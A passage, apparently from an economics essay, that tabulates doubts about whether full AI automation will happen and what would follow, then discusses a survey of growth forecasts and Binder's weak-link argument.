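| Doubt | Will full automation happen? | What would follow if it did? |
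|---|---|---|
| Some essential tasks will always need people | Yes | |
| AI will affect few tasks in the next decade | Yes | |
| Regulation or public opposition | Yes, if it keeps robots out | Yes, if it slows construction |
| Energy, materials and equipment run short | | Yes |
| People can't afford the output | | Yes |
| Owners consume instead of reinvesting | | Yes |

The survey by Karger and colleagues gives some evidence against the claim that capability is the main issue. Most of the disagreement about long-run growth came from different beliefs about the effects of AI progress, rather than about the progress itself. Many respondents who imagined robots that could work in any factory still expected the economy to take around 20 years to double.

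This forecast doesn't show that economists reject Binder's result, because the rapid scenario falls short of full automation. In it, AI surpasses people at most tasks, not all of them, and robots can "assist" in a factory without necessarily running it. Someone who believes in weak links can accept that scenario and still forecast 3.5%. A clearer test would be to ask the same people how fast steel, electricity and machinery production would grow if robots could do every job in those industries, including repairs. Anyone who still answered 3.5% would have to explain what held production back, and that explanation could be checked against the input-output tables.
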